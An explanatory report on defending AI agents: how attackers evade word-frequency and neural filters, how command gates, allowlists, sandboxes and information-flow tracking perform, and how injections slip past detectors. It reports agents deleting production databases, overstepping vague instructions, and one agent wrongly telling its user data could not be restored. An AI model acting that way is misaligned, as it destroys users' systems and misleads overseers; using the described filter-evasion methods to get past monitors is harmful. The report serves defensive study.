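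A year later, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the scores. They used about 500,000 Hotmail messages to train a naive Bayes filter and a *maximum entropy* filter, which also adds up word weights but learns them differently. Then they estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

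| How the spammer picks words | Test emails sent | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | 0 | Makes detection more likely | Makes detection more likely |
| Common English words | 0 | 898 | 845 |
| Words common in English but rare in spam | 0 | 112 | 149 |
| Quick search using the filter's verdicts | 3,083 / 4,262 | 59 | 20 |
| Thorough search using the filter's verdicts | 61,982 / 68,987 | 29 | 9 |

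Rows two and three use whichever collection of English texts worked best for the spammer. The maximum entropy filter made fewer errors on ordinary email, but it was much easier to defeat once the spammer could test it, because it gave some innocent words very large weights.

*Adversarial Learning*, by the same authors, studies the related problem of getting a single message past a filter with as few changes as possible, again without assuming that the attacker knows the filter perfectly. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, by Vorobeychik and Li, later generalised this kind of reverse engineering to classifiers that an algorithm can learn efficiently. This undermines the hope of keeping a filter's weights secret, because if a filter is simple enough to learn from examples, an attacker can also learn it from its verdicts.

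These experiments all used email meant for people, but word-frequency filters for prompts calculate their scores the same way, so they have the same weakness. In the earlier example, adding "please" and "write" lowered a prompt's estimated probability of attack from 0.27 to 0.08. An attacker probably has more freedom when the reader is a model instead of a person. Dalvi and colleagues note that a spammer won't alter an email so much that it no longer sells the product. A model, however, may follow an instruction buried in padding that would put off any customer.

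Defenders have several good replies. Many attackers are lazy, and the table's first two rows show how badly a lazy attacker can do. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Virus Bulletin, 2006), a sceptical look at attacks on spam filters, cited the same finding. Searching for good words takes thousands of test messages, which a company can limit or notice. If the filter checks an agent's outgoing commands inside a company's own network, an outsider may never learn its verdicts. This protection disappears if the attacker can buy or download the same filter and test it privately.

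Retraining helps as well. The words from the quick search cut the spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63% and the spam that maximum entropy blocked by almost 100%. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on altered spam, both blocked about as much as they had originally. This works if the operator can retrain faster than attackers can find new words, and if somebody labels the messages that got through. Email users provide these labels when they report spam. An agent's operator may find out about a missed command only after it has done damage.

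### What a good test score leaves open

A test score is an average over the attacks in the test. If a filter catches all 300 attacks in a test, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%, but only for new attacks from the same source. An adaptive attacker chooses the attacks the filter is worst at catching. In Dalvi and colleagues' experiment, the miss rate rose from 20% to 100% even though neither the filter nor what the spam was selling changed.

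Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure can try again. If each rewording has a 5% chance of getting through, independently of the others, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success and 50 give 92%. Similar rewordings tend to fail together, so blind attempts would succeed less often than this, though an attacker who adjusts after each failure could do better.

If most attackers don't adapt, a filter that catches 80% of their attempts still prevents a lot of harm, and it may also deter attackers for whom the extra work isn't worthwhile. People still use spam filters twenty years after researchers worked out how to beat them, but the stakes in email are almost the reverse of an agent's. Dalvi and colleagues treat one missed spam email as relatively insignificant and the loss of a legitimate one as potentially disastrous. For an agent that can delete a database, a single miss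 may be disastrous, while a false alarm often takes only a few seconds of somebody's time.

The bigger problem is how to interpret a pass. Suppose that 1% of actions are harmful and that a filter has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.02. About 0.2% of the actions it allows are then harmful, so a pass is evidence of safety. If attackers adapt until the recall falls to zero, about 1% of the allowed actions are harmful, the same as with no filter. A pass looks the same in both cases, so an operator who has only the old test score can't tell which case applies.

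### Harmful commands with no attacker

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from the company Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a "code freeze" that was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had panicked over empty query results. This explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because the agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, and he then restored it.

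Nobody had planted an instruction or disguised a request, so a filter trained on jailbreaks or injections had nothing to detect. Developers delete and rebuild test databases all the time, but this deletion was serious because it reached the production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that the company had started automatically separating development databases from production ones "to prevent this categorically", NDTV reported. That remedy did not involve examining the wording of commands.

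Similar accidents have happened with much newer models. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), described how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, which the developer could only partly restore from backups. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats such risks as a problem of authorisation. An agent can complete its task and still do damage through steps that seem reasonable for the goal but that the user never approved.

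An agent is especially likely to overstep when its instructions are vague. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents harmless but incomplete instructions for managing software systems. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted, by changing something the user hadn't meant it to touch or by having a broader or more destructive effect than the user intended. The researchers chose instructions that left room for such errors, so rates in everyday use should be lower.

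Incident catalogues suggest that accidents account for a large share of the harm agents do. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 199 incidents, including researchers' demonstrations. Of the 72 that happened in ordinary use, 62 involved no attacker and only 2 were prompt injections. The catalogue has 13 incidents without an attacker for 2025 and 77 for January to October 2026, whereas the number with an attacker grew only from 50 to 59. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells data-security products, found no outside attacker in 188 of 344 verified cases. Both counts probably understate attacks, because the owner of a deleted database notices at once, whereas the victim of a quiet data theft may never find out. Even so, an operator who screens only for signs of attack is ignoring a common way for agents to do damage.

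A defender could screen outgoing commands for destructive words instead of signs of attack. This would catch some accidents, including any that involved an explicit DROP TABLE, but it would also have stopped both harmless deletions in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*. The developers in that case had turned off approvals because routine confirmations kept interrupting their work, and a filter that stopped every deletion would bring back many of those interruptions.

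## The case for judging the parsed command and limiting the agent's powers

Supporters of the third position want a gate that determines what each outgoing command would do, and to which files, so that it doesn't have to stop every deletion. They also want to limit the agent's powers, because any gate will sometimes be wrong.

### How CARE checks a shell command

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a gate of this kind for shell commands. CARE checks each command just before it runs. It has the command itself and a few facts about the machine, such as which folder is the agent's workspace, but not the user's instruction or the conversation. It works in six steps:

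1. CARE rewrites the command in a standard form. It strips outer wrappers, tidies quotation marks and decodes simple encodings, all without running anything.
2. A parser turns the result into a *syntax tree*, which identifies the program, its arguments and any other program that receives its output. Risky structures get a score between 0 and 1. Passing output to an ordinary program scores 0.05, and passing it to one that executes whatever it receives scores 1. If the parser fails on a command that contains high-risk words, CARE blocks it.
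3. An effect classifier looks up the program in a list of about 250. Reading scores 0, writing local files 0.15, network transfers 0.40, changing permissions 0.75 and destroying data 1. A program that isn't on the list scores 0.35, and risky options raise any of these scores.
4. CARE works out which files the command names, following links to their real location. Reading a system settings file scores 0.10, writing to one scores 0.70, and any access to stored keys or passwords scores at least 0.85. Files in the workspace score 0.
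5. CARE compares the command with 139 risk patterns, 123 of them based on two public catalogues of attack techniques. The strongest match sets the score, and patterns from the catalogues carry more weight than handwritten ones.
6. CARE combines the four results:

score = 0.3 × effect + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. For scores in between, it blocks the command immediately if one piece of evidence is strong enough, such as a write to a protected file. Otherwise it passes the decision to a language model that is prompted to block when in doubt.

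Liu and colleagues trace the scoring of a harmless command, `rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/`, which a developer uses to copy finished software to another machine. The command needs no rewriting and has no risky structure. `rsync` counts as a network transfer, so the effect score is 0.40. The path score is 0, and a pattern for transfers between machines matches with a strength of 0.75. The total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just short of an automatic block. The pattern would have needed a strength of 0.80 to decide the result alone, so the command goes to the language model, which judges it safe.

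CARE therefore uses information that punctuation counts don't include, but its score doesn't show whether `rm -r backups` is harmless, because every folder in the workspace has a path score of 0, whatever it contains.

### The test on 549 commands

The main test contained 220 dangerous commands, mostly from two public collections of attack tests, and 329 harmless ones, mostly from a collection of everyday shell commands. Liu and colleagues had tuned CARE on 1,313 other commands from the same sources, and they put close variants of a command either all in the tuning set or all in the test set.

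| Filter | Kind | Recall | False-positive rate | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 regular expressions | Text patterns | 17.3% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer | Four layers of rules | 57.3% | 0.3% | 0.02 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | Neural text classifier | 39.6% | 1.2% | 50 ms |
| Granite Guardian | Neural text classifier | 82.3% | 45.9% | 17 ms |
| LLM judge | Prompted language model | 67.3% | 11.3% | 46 ms |
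| CARE without its language model | Parsed command and rules | 75.9% | 1.8% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | As above, with a model for unclear cases | 75.9% | 0.9% | 2.3 ms |

CARE caught 167 of the dangerous commands and blocked 3 of the harmless ones. IBM's Granite Guardian caught more but blocked almost half of the harmless commands. Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3 were at a disadvantage because their developers trained them to moderate text, and Liu and colleagues used them without modifying them.

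CARE also interfered little with ordinary work. In a separate test of 300 everyday shell tasks, an agent completed 57.0% with CARE, 57.3% with no filter, and 36.7% with Granite Guardian.

The language model contributed little to the main result. CARE consulted it on 23 commands, and it cleared three harmless file transfers that the rules alone would have blocked. This difference is too small to be statistically significant.

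The model also couldn't correct any of CARE's 53 misses, because they all scored below 0.15. The published weights suggest why, since an unlisted program with no other evidence against it scores 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, and CARE allows it. The word-frequency filters had the same weakness. With the model switched off, lowering CARE's threshold to 0.10 raised recall to 96.8% but also raised the false-positive rate to 23.1%.

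At realistic rates of dangerous commands, even a 0.9% false-positive rate produces many false alarms. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would catch about 76 of the 100 dangerous ones, miss 24 and block about 90 harmless ones. More than half of its blocks would be mistakes.

### How much of the work the parser does

Liu and colleagues also removed one part of CARE at a time, with the language model switched off. Removing the effect classifier lowered F1 by 26.7 points, from 85.0 to 58.3 on a scale of 100. Removing the path check lowered it by 17.0 points, removing the risk patterns by 9.5, and removing the syntax tree by only 1.8. Most of CARE's advantage therefore comes from its information about what particular programs do and which files matter.

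That knowledge is stored in a curated word list, so judging actions is closer to judging text than it seems. The two still differ, because CARE looks up the word that names the program, regardless of similar words elsewhere in the command. `grep delete notes.txt` searches a file for the word "delete", and the effect classifier treats it as reading, while a keyword filter might flag it. Program names are also harder to replace than English words, because the shell accepts only programs that exist on the machine.

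Many ordinary programs can do dangerous things, and no list covers them all. An agent can also write a script and then run it with a command that names the script but doesn't show what it does. CARE judges each command separately, and Liu and colleagues say it does not cover harm that builds up over several steps.

A checker and a shell may also interpret the same text differently. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 vulnerability in Claude Code, in which rewritten commands could get past a check intended to allow only commands that read data. CARE's first step is meant to prevent such mismatches, but it covers only the kinds of rewriting its developers anticipated.

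### Commands from other sources

Most of CARE's patterns come from the MITRE catalogue of attack techniques, and so do the labels on 137 of the 220 dangerous commands in the main test. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that sources may overlap, so they also tested CARE on three other collections: 69 commands that misuse ordinary programs to get around restrictions, 123 published exploit snippets, and 250 disguised versions of dangerous commands. They paired each collection with an equal number of harmless commands.

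| Filter | Misused programs, F1 | Exploit snippets, F1 | Disguised commands, F1 | False-positive rate across the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 regular expressions | 51.6 | 81.5 | 56.2 | 0–1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 76.3 | 69.0 | 91.7 | 4.4–6.5% |
| LLM judge | 83.6 | 74.0 | 87.8 | 22.0–25.2% |
| CARE | 68.9 | 66.3 | 88.6 | 8.1–13.0% |

On the exploit snippets, the plain regular expressions beat every other filter in the table, including CARE. Published exploits reuse the stock destructive phrases that such patterns match. CARE's false-positive rate was also about ten times as high as in the main test, partly because Liu and colleagues deliberately included harmless commands that look dangerous.

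More surprisingly, Llama Guard 3 had a higher F1 than CARE and fewer false alarms on all three of these collections, even though it missed 60% of the dangerous commands in the main test. CARE was about eight times faster. The ranking of the filters depends heavily on where the commands come from, so an operator whose agents issue other kinds of commands can't assume that CARE would do better.

In the last experiment, a coding model received 600 requests describing attacks and wrote a command for each. Liu and colleagues ran the commands in an isolated container and measured the share that got past the filter and ran successfully. It was 74.8% with no filter, 72.7% with the regular expressions and 70.0% with Llama Guard 3. Without its language model, CARE blocks every unclear command, and this version cut the share to 37.3%. Granite Guardian cut it to 26.3%, but only by blocking 72% of the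 commands.

Switching on CARE's language model raised the figure from 37.3% to 52.5%, because the model allowed many dangerous commands that the rules would have stopped. Liu and colleagues suggest it may have accepted them because the same model had written them. These percentages are useful for comparing filters, but they don't measure damage, since a command counted as harmful if it ran without failing.

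### AgentTrust and pattern scanning

*AgentTrust* applies nine kinds of text rewriting to expose disguised commands, then checks the results against 170 rules, without using a syntax tree. On 300 scenarios, it missed 5.4% of the actions it should have blocked, while a list of 50 simple patterns missed 88%. On a second set of 630 scenarios, AgentTrust missed 6.4% and the pattern list missed 85%. Without the rewriting, AgentTrust's miss rate on the second set rose to 15.7%.

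These results probably overstate how well AgentTrust works. Its developer labelled the first set himself, and after the second set exposed gaps, he added rules to fill them before calculating the final score. The paper acknowledges that this was not a test on unseen attacks and warns that the system's accuracy could give a false sense of security.

AgentTrust had a language model review every action that its rules hadn't blocked, and let the model make a verdict stricter but never more lenient. On the first set, misses fell from 5.4% to 0.8%, but false alarms rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. In CARE, by contrast, the model can only clear commands that the rules alone would block, which reduces false alarms but can let more attacks through. An operator who adds a model to a set of rules has to choose between reducing misses and reducing false alarms.

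*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) applies pattern matching to every kind of tool call. It extracts text from a call's arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting and up to 10,000 pieces of text, and compares it with 22 patterns for things like database attacks and sensitive file names. It flags any call that exceeds either limit as suspicious. In the paper's test, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all six of which were legitimate database queries.

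Liu and colleagues also used 22 patterns, which caught only 17% of the dangerous commands. The most likely explanation for the difference is the choice of attacks. Yuan and colleagues took their attacks from documented techniques of the sort their patterns describe, and they acknowledge that unseen variants may get through. Even for new attacks from the same source, catching 48 out of 48 is compatible with missing up to about 6%.

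Results also depend on how a tool is configured. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's framework, wrongly blocked 7.6% of harmless commands in Liu and colleagues' main test and 96.2% of harmless actions in AgentTrust's first set. The two tests used different prompts and underlying models, so neither figure describes the framework in general.

### Permitting only what a task needs

Unlike all these filters, limits on an agent's powers don't depend on recognising a dangerous request. If a payment tool can't send more than $500 a day, a hijacked agent can lose at most that much a day through it, however the attacker words the instruction. A filter that misses 1% of attacks doesn't limit how much money those attacks can take.

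The simplest limit is an *allowlist*, which permits the listed tools or commands and refuses everything else. The software around the model has to enforce it. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) compared two ways of keeping models away from tools they weren't authorised to use. Up to 37% of adversarial attempts succeeded when the prompt listed the permitted tools and forbade the rest, but none succeeded when separate software hid the unauthorised tools and refused calls to them.

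That zero follows from the design, because a model can't use a tool that the software won't run. It doesn't measure misuse of a permitted tool. The paper also excludes attacks that put malicious descriptions into the tool registry, and cases where an agent passes work to another agent with broader permissions.

An allowlist is one way to apply *least privilege*, the principle that a program should have only the powers its current task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which an operator can apply it, by restricting which tools the agent has, when it may call them, which files or recipients it may name, how much data comes back, and what powers it can hand to another agent. The paper argues that tests should count wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

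*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) describes AgentWarden, a system that guesses the type of task from the user's first message and offers the agent only the tools that such tasks usually need. For summarising documents, it cut the number of tools from 15 to 4. In a batch of 500 tasks, it blocked all 70 attempts to use the shell.

AgentWarden made almost no difference, though, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. Across 949 cases, it lowered the attackers' success rate only from 90.3% to 88.9%. Sidik and Rokach explain that the injections arrive in tool results, while their system governs tool calls. But an injection can do damage only through a tool call, so the main reason is probably that the attacks could use tools the task required. For example, an assistant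 that handles email has to be able to send it.

An agent restricted by AgentWarden completed almost as many AgentDojo tasks as an unrestricted one, but AgentWarden's rules would seriously handicap software development. Even its "code execution" category permits reading, writing and editing files but not using the shell, so the agent couldn't run its own tests. AgentWarden also never intercepted the shell commands that one agent framework ran through a local component without making a tool call.

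More precise rules could restrict recipients, folders or amounts, but somebody has to write them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) considers least privilege necessary but says writing the policies is an unsolved problem. It adds that tool rules fit poorly with agents that operate a computer or browser as a person would, because their actions have less well-defined meanings than tool calls.

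According to *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a system called Progent can have a language model draft the rules from the user's request. This saves work, but a vague request such as "clean up old branches" may produce equally vague rules. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also warns that a manipulated request could obtain broader permissions than the user intended.

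### Sandboxes and reversible actions

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that gives a program access only to chosen files and network connections. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, argues that the operating system should enforce this isolation, because it then works however the agent interprets language. For comparison, Ge estimates that if 1% of tool calls were attacks, only 22.7% of the calls blocked by the best locally run language-model judge would be attacks.

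A sandbox helps only if somebody turns it on and gives it sensible limits. Ge found that in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, the sandbox was optional and off by default. Tight limits also stop useful work. In a sandbox without network access, an agent couldn't complete the harmless `rsync` transfer, install software or deploy a website.

Looser limits leave gaps. *AgentTrust* points out that an agent that sends out a customer database over a permitted connection never leaves its sandbox. An agent with a password for a live database can destroy that database from inside a well-isolated container. Replit's remedy of separating the development and production databases was therefore an important addition to any isolation of the agent itself.

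Operators can also make actions reversible by moving deleted files to a holding folder, copying a database before each change, or delaying outgoing email for a few minutes. Reversibility is the first criterion in *AgentTrust*'s labelling rules, which rate any irreversible action as at least high risk. When deletions can be undone, they need fewer approval prompts, which would have helped the developers who turned their prompts off because of constant interruptions.

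Backups need extra storage, cause some delay and take work to keep where the agent can't delete them. They may also be incomplete, as they were in the case Antipov described, and they don't help once somebody else has copied confidential data.

### Tracking where information came from

An email assistant needs to read messages from strangers and to send messages, so an allowlist or sandbox cannot remove either power without making the assistant useless. *Information-flow tracking* instead limits how the assistant can use the two together. The software labels each piece of data with its origin and permitted readers, and checks the labels before a tool call.

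In CaMeL, a 2025 system, one language model works only from the user's request and writes a short program that fixes the order of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted text. If the program emails a report to an address found in some meeting notes, an attacker who edits the notes can't add a step but can still change the address. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL therefore records each value's sources and permitted readers, and a policy can refuse the call when the address comes from an untrusted source.

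*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's injection attacks while keeping task performance comparable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest and says it should shrink as models get better at planning.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system called FIDES and gives the rules for combining labels. Anything derived from an untrusted input is also untrusted. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. One policy permits an important action only if no untrusted data influenced it, and another permits a message only if every recipient may read its contents.

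The first policy, applied strictly, would stop an agent from sending anything after it read a single outside email. FIDES avoids this by storing the email under a name such as `#read_emails_0`. The planning model can tell another tool to use the stored text without reading it. A separate model can answer a limited question about the email, such as whether it requests a meeting. An attacker might make that answer wrong, but a yes or no can't contain new instructions.

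Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In their tests, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded with the policies switched on. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
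| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent under the same policies. But for an operator who currently has no protection, switching to FIDES would lower the average from 84% to 50%. A stronger model, o1, used the stored values better and raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so the loss should be smaller with current models.

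Better models can't remove all of the problem. Many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what happens in an injection. The user may want the agent to pay the bill, but labeling the bill only as "untrusted" can't distinguish a genuine one from a fraudulent one.

The absence of successful attacks also depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real operator has no list of attacks to work from. Even with perfect labels, an attacker can still distort a summary or infer limited information from which tools the agent calls.

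Information-flow tracking also does little to prevent accidents, which accounted for most of the catalogued incidents in ordinary use. When the agent deleted branches on the shared server, the user's instruction was trusted and the branch names could well have been too, so a policy based on trust would have allowed the deletion. Running the agent under an account without permission to delete shared branches would have prevented the deletion, and a backup would have made it easy to undo.

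## Whether detection survives rewording, translation and encoding

The more an operator can trust a filter, the less they need narrow permissions and backups. Much of the disagreement between the three positions is therefore about how often filters still detect an attack after the attacker changes its text. An attacker can *reword* a request in the same language, *translate* it into another, or *encode* it by replacing its characters according to a rule that the recipient can reverse. A filter that handles one of these changes well may fail completely on another.

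### A detector of changes in writing style

An injected instruction adds a second author to a document, so the writing style may change where the injection begins. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a detector that looks for such changes in the documents an agent reads. The detector is part of prompt-shield, an open-source library of injection detectors, and relies almost entirely on surface statistics.

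The detector divides a text into windows of 50 tokens that overlap by half. In each window it measures nine features: the frequency of function words such as "the" and "of", average word length, average sentence length, punctuation density, the share of the vocabulary that occurs only once, an index of vocabulary richness, the frequency of certain imperative verbs, the share of capital letters, and the share of words written entirely in capitals. It scales the nine values and divides each by their total, so that they add up to 1. If p₁ to p₉ are the results for one window and q₁ to q₉ are those for the next, the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between the windows is

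JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2.

The divergence is 0 when both windows have the same proportions, and it can't exceed 1. The detector flags a text if the largest divergence between neighbouring windows is above a threshold, which was 0.06 in one of Munirathinam's tests.

Suppose the detector uses only three features: function words, punctuation and capitals. An ordinary business paragraph has values of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If the next window contains an instruction written in capitals and has values of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, the divergence is 0.15, and the detector flags the document. If the instruction is written in the same style as the text around it and the values are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the divergence is only 0.005, and the detector lets the document through.

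Munirathinam tested the detector on 80 synthetic documents and 50 held-out documents, all built from templates. He built the synthetic set knowing what his detectors measured, and gave it blatant injections, such as directives in capitals. The held-out documents imitate emails, meeting notes and other business texts, and their injections match the conversational tone of the surrounding text. Some configurations also included regular expressions and an alignment detector, which compares a text with 187 known attack phrases, allowing for listed synonyms and extra words.

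| Documents | Detectors in use | Injections caught | Harmless documents flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Regular expressions | 24 of 30 | 0 of 50 | 0.889 |
| Synthetic | Regular expressions, style | 30 of 30 | 0 of 50 | 1.000 |
| Synthetic | Regular expressions, style, alignment | 30 of 30 | 0 of 50 | 1.000 |
| Held-out | Style | 0 of 30 | 2 of 20 | 0.000 |
| Held-out | Regular expressions, style, alignment | 22 of 30 | 2 of 20 | 0.815 |

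Munirathinam describes the style detector's F1 as collapsing from 1.000 to 0.000, but the two scores come from different configurations. The detector ran alone on the held-out documents, whereas on the synthetic documents it ran with regular expressions that caught 24 of the 30 injections by themselves. The combination of all three methods is the only configuration he tested on both sets, and its recall fell from 100% to 73%.

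Zero recall is still a bad result for the style detector, even though 30 attacks are too few to rule out a true recall of up to about 10%. Both of its false alarms were on wiki pages, where a list followed by ordinary prose can look like a change of author. The three detectors together also flagged two harmless documents, presumably the same two. If so, the style detector added only false alarms in this test. It might do better against shouted injections, but the held-out set contained none.

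The detector also skips any text shorter than 100 tokens, because its nine measurements are too unstable on short samples. In InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections hidden in tool results, the median tool result is about 20 tokens long, so the detector would skip nearly all of the benchmark's 2,108 cases.

The regular expressions did better than the style detector, but their success depended on the kind of attack. Munirathinam ran them on 8,276 attacks from InjecAgent and two other benchmarks, and they caught 63%. They caught about 92% of explicit attempts to override earlier instructions and 99% of attempts to extract data, which often contain recognisable phrases or addresses, but only about 37% of subtler injections that read like ordinary requests. The same patterns caught 1 of 60 on a collection of chat prompts made up mostly of reworded attacks.

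The patterns' false alarm rate varied just as much. They flagged none of the 56 harmless prompts in that chat collection, but 56 of 176 harmless requests in AgentHarm, a benchmark of instructions to agents. Legitimate administrative requests often combine the same verbs and nouns as harmful ones.

### How much a score depends on the test set

Akinrele and Gowda tested several kinds of detector on chat prompts. They trained their own detectors on 694 prompts, then tested them on new prompts from the same collections and on three sets from elsewhere. One set contained harmful requests and ordinary instructions, another paired injections with harmless prompts that contain typical attack wording, and the third was a large standard injection benchmark. The table shows each detector's recall when it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless prompts.

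| Detector | Same collections | Harmful requests | Injections and lookalikes | Standard injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies (TF-IDF) | 62% | 28% | 54% | 15% |
| RoBERTa, a neural classifier | 96% | 58% | 35% | 31% |
| DeBERTa, a neural classifier | 94% | 52% | 60% | 29% |
| LLM Guard's neural injection scanner | 27% | 21% | 0.3% | 33% |

Akinrele and Gowda used the scanner from LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit, without retraining it. It did best of the four detectors on standard injections, but it caught almost nothing when the harmless prompts contained attack wording. RoBERTa did best on the harmful requests but worse than the word counter on injections with lookalikes.

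The ranking also changes with the false-positive rate an operator will accept. At a 1% rate, DeBERTa caught 35% of injections with lookalikes and the word counter caught 23%. At a 10% rate, the word counter caught 75% and DeBERTa caught 64%. DeBERTa's results were very unstable, though, and its recall at the 5% rate had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across three training runs. On standard injections at a 1% rate, DeBERTa and RoBERTa each caught about 10% and the word counter caught 4%.

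Adding flags for suspicious phrases to the word counter could make it much worse. When Akinrele and Gowda added yes-or-no flags for explicit attack wording, such as references to system prompts or attempts to override rules, its recall on injections with lookalikes fell from 54% to 5% at a 5% false-positive rate. The harmless prompts contained many of the same cues, so the detector needed a much stricter threshold to avoid flagging them.

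Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers set the threshold for each false-positive rate using scores from the test set, whereas an operator has to choose one before seeing the traffic. This also means that poorly chosen thresholds can't explain the detectors' low recall on unfamiliar sources.

A larger experiment suggests why scores fall on new sources. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that take as input a language model's internal activations as it processes a text. These activations contain much more information than counts of words or characters. Fomin used 18 collections containing about 105,000 texts, including chat prompts, emails and tool results. After merging two closely related collections, he trained each probe on all the collections but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for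 each collection in turn.

Fomin evaluated the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. With a random split, the main probe's AUC was 0.996, so it misranked about 1 pair in 250. With *leave-one-dataset-out testing*, its AUC was 0.912, or about 1 misranked pair in 11. On one collection, accuracy was 94.5% when the training data included other texts from that collection and 69.1% when it didn't.

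The probes could do well on a random split by recognising which collection a text came from. Six collections contained only attacks and five contained only harmless texts, so a probe could label company emails harmless from their collection's format alone. In a separate test, a classifier identified a text's collection with 96.6% accuracy. But the gap between random-split and held-out results was also large for collections that mixed attacks with harmless texts. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none improved the held-out results by more than 0.7 percentage points.

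Some complete failures also don't show up in the averages. When Fomin left the InjecAgent benchmark out of training, a probe on Llama 3.1 caught 98.9% of that benchmark's attacks, while a probe on a smaller Qwen model caught none. An operator therefore can't assume that a good average on held-out sources applies to the source their agent will use.

The probes still caught more injections in documents than the text-only detectors in the comparison. At its default threshold, the Llama 3.1 probe caught 67%, compared with 37% for Prompt Guard 2 and 27% for Llama Guard. But it also flagged 6.8% of harmless texts, compared with 0.4% for Prompt Guard 2 and 3.0% for Llama Guard. Zenity Labs says in *Looking Inside*, its own account of Fomin's research, that this false-positive rate is too high for the probe to be "a standalone solution".

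An LLM judge's detection rate also depended on the wording of its own instructions. Fomin tried four versions, and the judge's recall on injections in documents ranged from 11% to 93%. The version that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless texts. A result for an LLM judge therefore means little without the exact instructions it was given.

Moving to a new source changes the topic, format and type of attack as well as the wording. These experiments are good evidence about unfamiliar attacks in general, but measuring the effect of rewording requires keeping the request the same.

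### Rewording

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tests how rewording affects neural guards designed or prompted to protect agents. The researchers rewrote the same English instructions with typing errors, in four styles produced by language models, and as a human paraphrase. They measured how often each guard's verdict changed, compared with a placebo condition that accounts for changes unrelated to rewording.

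Rewording made little difference. It changed at most 1.4 percentage points more of the general-purpose models' verdicts than the placebo did, but 3.5 points more for ShieldAgent, a purpose-built guard. Recall fell only for gpt-oss-120b under terse instructions, by 1.3 points. Polite, wordy instructions had a larger effect on false alarms in some small models, lowering one model's false-positive rate by 4.8 points and raising another's by 3.0.

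This is good evidence that neural guards can handle ordinary differences in style. But an adaptive attacker would choose rewordings that got past the guard, and these were not selected that way.

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) measures how often an agent carries out injections, which are instructions hidden in material it reads. It compares fixed injections with ones that an automated attacker adapted to each defence. The table gives results for AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

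| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adapted attacks that succeed | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 52.5% | 65.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 56.1% | 49.7% | 62.6% |
| DataFilter | 12.8% | 33.8% | 64.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 26.7% | 44.5% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 7.9% | 16.0% | 47.4% |
| CAD | 0.0% | 8.0% | 57.6% |
| Progent | 7.9% | 7.8% | 62.0% |

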